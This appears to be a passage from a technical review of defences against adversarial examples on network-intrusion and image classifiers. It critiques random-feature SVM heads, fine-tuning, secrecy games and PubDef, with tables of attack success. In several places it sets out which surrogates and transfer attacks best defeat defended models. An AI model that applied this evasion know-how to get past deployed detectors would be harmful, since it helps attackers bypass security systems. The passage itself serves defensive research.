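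Nowroozi and colleagues explain the zero by saying that an attacker who faces the full feature set knows all the positions. This can't be the cause, because the attacks never used the positions. Elsewhere in the paper they write that a difference in structure between source and target is sometimes enough to prevent transfer, but none of their results with all features show this. The description of a related data deposit, *Defeating Adversarial Attacks Againt Adversarial attacks in Network Security* (2022), makes the same claim and still refers to an "image manipulation detector", so the claim seems to have been carried over from the 2019 work.

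The SVM's detection rate of zero may be wrong. DeepFool failed on the shallow network in 62% of cases, so that network still classified about 310 of the 500 DeepFool pictures as malicious. The SVM used the same features and was 96% accurate on ordinary traffic, so it should have detected most of these.

The change between k = 400 and k = n is also too abrupt. For the shallow network, accuracy under attack averages about 66%, 57%, 70%, 69%, 61% and 70% as k rises from 5 to 400, with no clear trend. It then drops to zero when all 1,728 features are used, even though accuracy on ordinary traffic is the same as with 400 features, to two decimal places. In the 2019 tests, protection mostly faded gradually as k approached n.

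One possible cause is the Gaussian kernel, because it lets the sign of an SVM's constant term b decide the label of every picture whose features lie far from the training data. A single SVM with the wrong sign would then score zero against every attack. Fifty SVMs with mixed signs would average between zero and 100%, with similar scores for very different attacks. The shallow network at k = 200 and k = 400 fits this pattern, because its matched scores vary by less than four points although the distortion varies widely. An average of 70% could mean that every SVM catches 70% of the attacks, or that 35 of the 50 catch all of them and 15 catch none.

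A simpler possibility is that the team made an error in scaling or storing the attacked pictures before the full-feature test. Both explanations are guesses, but someone with the original data could settle the question by checking the scores of the 50 individual SVMs, training a few more SVMs on all n features, and measuring the accuracy of each on the same 500 records before the attack. Until someone does this, the 0% result is a poor baseline, so the difference between 0% and 70% is a poor estimate of how much the random draw contributes.

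### The comparison with fine-tuning on attacked samples

Nowroozi and colleagues compare random features with another defence, which continues training the original network on attacked samples labelled as malicious. In the original version of this defence, the defender uses samples from the most powerful attack, hoping that a network that resists it will also resist weaker ones. Nowroozi and colleagues had recommended the method for traffic classifiers in 2021. On the domain-name network, it had cut the success rates of transferred attacks from 63% and 100% to 2% or less.

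In the 2022 paper, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of each network on each set of attacked pictures, then tested every copy in two stages. The first stage used the pictures already built on the original network. Every copy of the deep network classified at least 95% of each set correctly. The nine copies of the shallow network classified at least 97% of every set correctly, except for the PGD pictures. On those, the copy tuned on PGD scored 98% and two others scored about 90%. The other six failed almost completely, probably because PGD had changed the pictures much more than the attacks those copies were trained on.

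In the second stage, the team attacked the fine-tuned networks directly. They report that the attacks fooled these networks perfectly, so they reject fine-tuning. They did not run a second stage on the SVMs. The next table compares the results, using the version of each defence with the best worst-case score.

| Test | Fine-tuned network | SVMs on random features, matched |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the original network, shallow | 98–100% (tuned on PGD) | 69–71% (k = 400) |
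| Attacks on the original network, deep | 100% (tuned on I-FGSM, PGD or L-BFGS) | 62–71% (k = 200) |
| New attacks on the defended model | Close to 0% | Not tested |

Fine-tuning did much better when the two methods were compared at the same stage. The paper claims that random features are more effective, but it compares the SVMs' first-stage results with the fine-tuned networks' second-stage results.

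The fine-tuning scores have two weaknesses that could make fine-tuning look better than it is. The paper gives no accuracy on ordinary traffic after fine-tuning, and a network that had learned to label everything malicious would score 100%. The team also seems to have used the same 500 records throughout, so a copy tuned on one attack may already have seen another version of every record in its test.

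A second stage for the SVMs would have needed little extra work. The team had 50 SVMs for each k, so they could have attacked one or several of them through the extractor and tested the results on the others. This would have been an adaptive attack by someone who knows the design but not the key. Letting the attacker see the SVM in use, as the attacker could see the fine-tuned networks, would be unfair because the defence assumes that the draw stays secret. The comparison shows that an attacker with full access defeats fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how the SVMs would fare against an attacker who has the same access except for the key.

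### The journal version and the 2025 extension

In the 2024 journal version, Nowroozi and colleagues add experiments on VIPPrint, a collection of printed and scanned images. Changing pixels freely makes more sense there than in traffic records. In the abstract, they repeat the main figure of over 60% and the claim that random features outperform fine-tuning.

In July 2025, Nowroozi and colleagues published an extension that again uses UNSW-NB15 and the same eight attacks. They report that the target network's effectiveness rises to over 60% against all eight, the same threshold as three years earlier. The extension also covers attacks based on transfer learning, as well as label flipping, in which the attacker gives some training examples the wrong label. The reported effectiveness against label flipping is over 80%.

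The label-flipping result has little to do with secrecy, because wrong labels corrupt the training data whichever features the defender draws afterwards, and an attacker doesn't need the key to flip them. Any benefit would have to come from the classifier itself, for instance because an SVM trained on a few features is less able to fit the wrong labels. The abstract doesn't give the share of labels that the attacker flipped or the result for an SVM with all the features, and both are needed to judge how good 80% is.

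The extension's abstract also mentions attackers with perfect knowledge. This label probably describes what the attacker could know rather than what the attack used. In 2022, the "semi-knowledge" attacker knew the positions of the features but built the attack without them. If the attacker with perfect knowledge did use the extractor, the drawn features and the SVM to build the attack, an accuracy above 60% would be remarkable. It would mean that random selection protects a network even without a secret, which no earlier result suggests. Gradient attacks on Gaussian SVMs have existed since 2013, and in the Gaussian model, evasion is easier when the classifier uses a small subset that the attacker knows. The abstract doesn't mention attacks on the SVMs themselves or on averages over many draws.

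## 2025 to 2026: measuring what secrecy about a defence is worth

The attackers in the 2019 and 2022 tests of random deep features did not know that the defender had replaced the network's head. Security researchers disagree about whether such tests are worth running. Recent experiments make it possible to estimate how much a defender gains from an attacker's ignorance, although none used random features.

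### The dispute over obscurity

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, hold that a defence must work against an attacker who knows exactly how it operates. They allow the defender a small secret, as Kerckhoffs's principle does, provided that the defender can replace it efficiently after a leak and an attacker cannot learn anything about it by querying the system. They see "no justification" for testing a defence against an attacker who is unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner used such an attacker in a 2017 paper, but only to show that some defences failed even against an unaware attacker, and they now discourage people from citing that paper as a precedent.

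Their best argument is that other researchers soon found flaws in the tests behind most published defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes successful attacks on seven defences, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks on thirteen more, each built around the defence's likely weakness. A second argument is that a defence that withstands informed attackers will also withstand uninformed ones, whereas one tested only against uninformed attackers may still fail against informed ones.

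Random feature selection meets the first of the two conditions, but it meets the second only if attackers can't send queries. The published tests on networks also fall short of the standard in *Obfuscated Gradients*, which requires that the attacker at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model. The attackers in those tests had neither this knowledge nor query access for the new head.

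The opposing case starts from what attackers do in practice. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that anyone with enough resources will get past any defence, so a defence should aim to increase the resources an attack requires. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They also obtained about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that a security company's phishing detector had been uncertain about. Most were unlike the training data, and in a small sample of the rest, the phishers had used tricks known for decades. If few attackers know much about their target, a defence that stops only poorly informed ones but takes few resources to run could prevent a good deal of harm.

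Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, and the results support the claim that outsiders' access is limited. Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, the access an attack with perfect knowledge needs. Another 34.6% let outsiders submit inputs but kept the model private. In 7.4% of cases, outsiders could submit data but saw no output, so an attacker would have to rely on transfer. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on that situation. Respondents described their own systems, and about a quarter left at least one of the relevant questions unanswered.

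The survey also found that 48.1% of respondents fine-tune a third party's model. An attacker may therefore be able to download a close copy of the feature extractor, which would weaken defences that change only the head.

An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues considered it reasonable for a defence to be robust when attackers can only send queries, but not for it to work only because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues called the observation legitimate, but replied that journals and conferences shouldn't reject a defence merely because it assumes an attacker with limited knowledge, provided that such an attacker is likely to exist. Both sides can therefore accept a test in which the attacker knows that the defence selects features at random but doesn't know which ones it selected. The 2019 and 2022 tests are defensible only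 if attackers who have the original network and can compute its gradients won't consider that the defender changed the classifier.

A defence against gradient attacks is of little use if real attackers don't compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) draws this conclusion for network intrusion detectors and considers the overhead of most such defences high for what they achieve. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could use random search instead of gradients, trying many small changes and keeping the best. The lack of gradient attacks in the 2022 evidence is therefore only partly reassuring, and attackers may have changed their methods since.

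### Does it help to know whether the target is defended?

The benchmark by Fenaux and colleagues measures the value of keeping a very small fact secret, namely whether the defender's image classifier is ordinary ("undefended") or hardened against adversarial examples ("defended"). The defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection that ranks models by how well they resist attack. The benchmark used 18 of the 181 models as surrogates and the rest as targets. No attack could change a pixel by more than 8/255 of the full range on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

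The table shows how many percentage points the nine attacks added, on average, to the targets' error rates. The defended surrogate is the one with median robustness in each collection.

| Data | Target | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 71.4 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet | Defended | 1.7 | 4.2 |

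The attacker does better with the matching surrogate in every row. Earlier benchmarks used only undefended surrogates, which made defended models look safer than they were. On CIFAR-10, the most damaging attack from an undefended surrogate added 4.61 points to the error of defended targets, while the most damaging one from a defended surrogate added 17.19.

The defended surrogate's robustness seemed to matter little. Fenaux and colleagues tested ten surrogates from across the CIFAR-10 ranking and found that the correlations between their robustness and the damage done by attacks made with them lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten models, correlations of that size don't rule out a moderate effect.

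### The ImageNet game

An attacker who doesn't know which kind of model the defender uses has to guess, and the defender can try to be unpredictable. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker's payoff is the error rate of the defender's model on attacked images. The ImageNet payoffs for VNI-FGSM, a variant of I-FGSM designed to transfer better, are as follows.

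| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

Suppose the defender uses an undefended model with probability q. The best q makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker, because otherwise the attacker would simply use the better one:

$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q).$$

This gives q = 6.40/29.72, or about 21.5%, and a payoff of 36.07% with either surrogate. By the same reasoning, the attacker should use an undefended surrogate about 5.3% of the time.

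In the public version of the game, the defender must choose one kind of model and reveal the choice to the attacker. The defender does better with a defended model, and the attacker matches it for a payoff of 36.41%. Secrecy is therefore worth 0.34 percentage points, or 17 of the 5,000 test images.

Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on both data sets. The defender lost between 0.02 and 1.04 points from disclosure in 11 of the 18 cases and nothing in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the loss from disclosure was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

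Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can damage security. The direction of the effect follows from the game, but the measured differences are too small to rely on. Replacing the median defended surrogate with the most robust one lowers VNI-FGSM's payoff against defended ImageNet targets from 36.41% to 36.05%, and secrecy makes a difference of about the same size.

The 0.34 points also come entirely from the defended models' lower accuracy on ordinary images. Without an attack, the defended models misclassify 28.34% of the images and the undefended models misclassify 24.22%. If the payoff counted only the errors that VNI-FGSM adds, a defended target would be the better choice against either surrogate. The defender would then have no reason to mix defended and undefended models, so secrecy would be worth nothing. The same holds for four of the other five attacks for which disclosure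 left the defender worse off on ImageNet.

### A secret policy and a secret draw

In the public version of the game, the defender reveals more than transparency requires. The defender could announce the policy of using an undefended model 21.5% of the time and hide only which model is running. Knowing the policy would not help the attacker, who would still get 36.07% with either surrogate. The 0.34 points are therefore the value of keeping the random choice of model secret, which Kerckhoffs's principle allows.

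Hiding the whole defence is worth much more if the attacker does not suspect that there is one. An attacker who assumes that every target is undefended gets a payoff of 30.01% instead of 36.41% against a defended ImageNet model. This false assumption is worth 6.40 points to the defender, almost 19 times as much as the secret draw. With the same attack on CIFAR-10, it is worth 13.79 points, while the secret draw is worth nothing.

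An attacker can remove most of this advantage without a leak. Always using a defended surrogate yields at least 34.84% on ImageNet, whatever the defender does, so secrecy can lower the attacker's result by at most 1.57 points from the full 36.41%. The attacker only has to consider that the target might be defended, and published papers make that possibility well known.

### What this implies for a secret feature subset

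Fenaux and colleagues did not test a secret choice of features, and their 0.34 points could overestimate or underestimate what that secrecy is worth. Their defender has only two options, one of which is much worse if the attacker expects it, so the defender has little to keep secret. A defender who selects features at random has an enormous number of subsets to choose from, many of them about equally accurate, so an attacker can't rule out most of them. On the other hand, all the resulting heads share an extractor, so an attacker who has that extractor already has a surrogate very similar to the target.

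The same reasoning does show what an experiment on random features would have to measure. Let a be the average success rate of the best attack by someone who knows which features were drawn, and c that of the best attack by someone who knows everything except the draw. The secret draw is then worth

$$a - c.$$

Nobody appears to have measured *a* for features learned by a network. The transfer rates of attacks on the original head are only a lower limit for *c*, because an attacker who knows the design could instead attack an average over many heads, as Chen and colleagues did with hand-designed features.

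In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect a high c when the options resemble one another. They studied purifiers, which try to clean an image before it reaches a classifier. An attack built on one purifier fooled systems with other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average, with changes of at most 4/255. They warn that switching randomly among defences offers little protection if they are all sensitive to the same perturbations. They also doubt that keeping a defence private helps much, because the general method is usually public and an attacker can use a public example as the surrogate.

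Wang and colleagues' design is nearly the reverse of random feature selection, because the attacker's system and the target share a classifier but differ in the stage before it. They argue that attacks don't always transfer between systems with a shared classifier, since attacks built on weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong ones. For random feature selection, the question is whether classifier heads trained on different feature subsets differ as much as a weak and a strong purifier, or as little as two strong purifiers.

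### Do hardened surrogates transfer better to every target?

The value of hiding whether a model is defended depends on the matching effect, and *Defense That Attacks* contradicts half of that effect. It compares ordinary models with versions of the same architectures trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training). Four small models of each kind served as surrogates and eight larger ones of each kind as targets. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet pictures and the losses, calculated from the published accuracies without an attack.

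| Surrogate | Target | Accuracy under attack | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 32.88% | 45.4 |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 26.58% | 51.7 |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 48.09% | 16.2 |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 51.2 |

Both studies find that hardened surrogates work far better against hardened targets, but they disagree about ordinary targets. On ImageNet, Fenaux and colleagues' attacks did about four times as much damage when built on an undefended surrogate as when built on a defended one. Here, the hardened surrogates have a modest advantage of 6.3 points.

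The most obvious difference is the strength of the attack. *Defense That Attacks* allows changes of up to 16/255, four times the limit that Fenaux and colleagues used on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues caution that an attack at 16/255 may lower accuracy just by damaging the picture, even if the two models share no weakness. An analysis in *Defense That Attacks* suggests why the higher limit might favour hardened surrogates. In a picture of an ostrich, a hardened network relied on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied more on feather texture and background. Disturbing a whole body probably takes a larger change than disturbing a texture, but a large enough change to the body could affect almost any model.

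The choice of attack may matter too. *Defense That Attacks* uses only one attack, momentum integrated gradients, whose inventors designed it to transfer between convolutional networks and transformers. Fenaux and colleagues averaged results over nine attacks, including two that did little damage in most tests.

A third difference is how thoroughly the surrogates were hardened. *Defense That Attacks* trained its models to resist changes of only 2/255, so they may still share many weaknesses with ordinary networks. Fenaux and colleagues have one result that fits this explanation. Of the nine attacks they used, LGV was by far the best at attacking undefended targets from defended surrogates, and it continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate, which may undo some of the hardening. But their least robust defended surrogate did slightly worse against undefended targets than the median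 one, which counts against this explanation. The larger limit on pixel changes is a more convincing explanation, and running both sets of surrogates at 4/255 and 16/255 would test it.

If the results of *Defense That Attacks* hold generally, a hardened surrogate is the attacker's better choice whether or not the target is hardened, so in a game with these payoffs, hiding whether the target is hardened is worth nothing. The defender would even do better with an ordinary model, which classifies 26.58% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 13.16% for a hardened one. However, this comparison applies only to attacks this strong, which made changes eight times as large as those the hardened targets had trained against.

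### Training against transferred attacks instead

A defender who expects transferred attacks can also train a model to resist them. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker who can use any public model as a source network but can't train one or search for an attack by querying the target. The defender picks a few public models trained in different ways, builds PGD attacks on them, and trains a new network on both ordinary and attacked images.

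Sitawarin and colleagues compared this with a random choice of model. They trained four models, each on attacks from a different public network, and let the defender pick among them at random. When the attacker and defender both chose their probabilities optimally, the defender's accuracy under attack was 73.0%. A single model trained on attacks from all four networks requires no secret random choice, and its accuracy was at least 17 points higher, ranging from 90.4% to 96.3% depending on which network the attacker used.

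They then tested the full method with 11 attack algorithms on 24 public models, or 264 combinations. The attacker was allowed to know which combination worked best.

| Data | Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet | None | 80.4% | 0.0% |
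| ImageNet | Adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

The CIFAR-10 model had seen only four of the 264 combinations in training. Its accuracy under the worst unseen combination was 1.7 points lower than under the worst of those four. On ImageNet the difference was 7.6 points. Attacks on several public models at once were no more effective than the best attack on a single model.

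Including source networks with different kinds of training mattered most. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the network trained to resist random image corruption, such as blur or noise, lowered accuracy under attack by 31.7 points. This fits Fenaux and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer best between models with the same kind of training.

PubDef's method can be published, but the network's weights must still be kept secret, because an attacker who has them can reduce its accuracy to 0% with ordinary PGD. The Square attack, which needs only queries to the network, cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8% with 1,000 queries per image. Adding random noise to each query raised that to 75.6% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 96.1% to 92.6%.

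Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker might get past the defence by training a private surrogate. The natural choice would be a second network trained by the published PubDef method, since attackers do better when their surrogate matches the target. The 264 combinations don't include this attack.

PubDef protects a network by retraining all of it, including the feature extractor. A defender could instead use the same images to train only a head on randomly drawn features, which would take much less computation. That might stop more of the attacks built on the original head, but it would leave the extractor open to feature matching.
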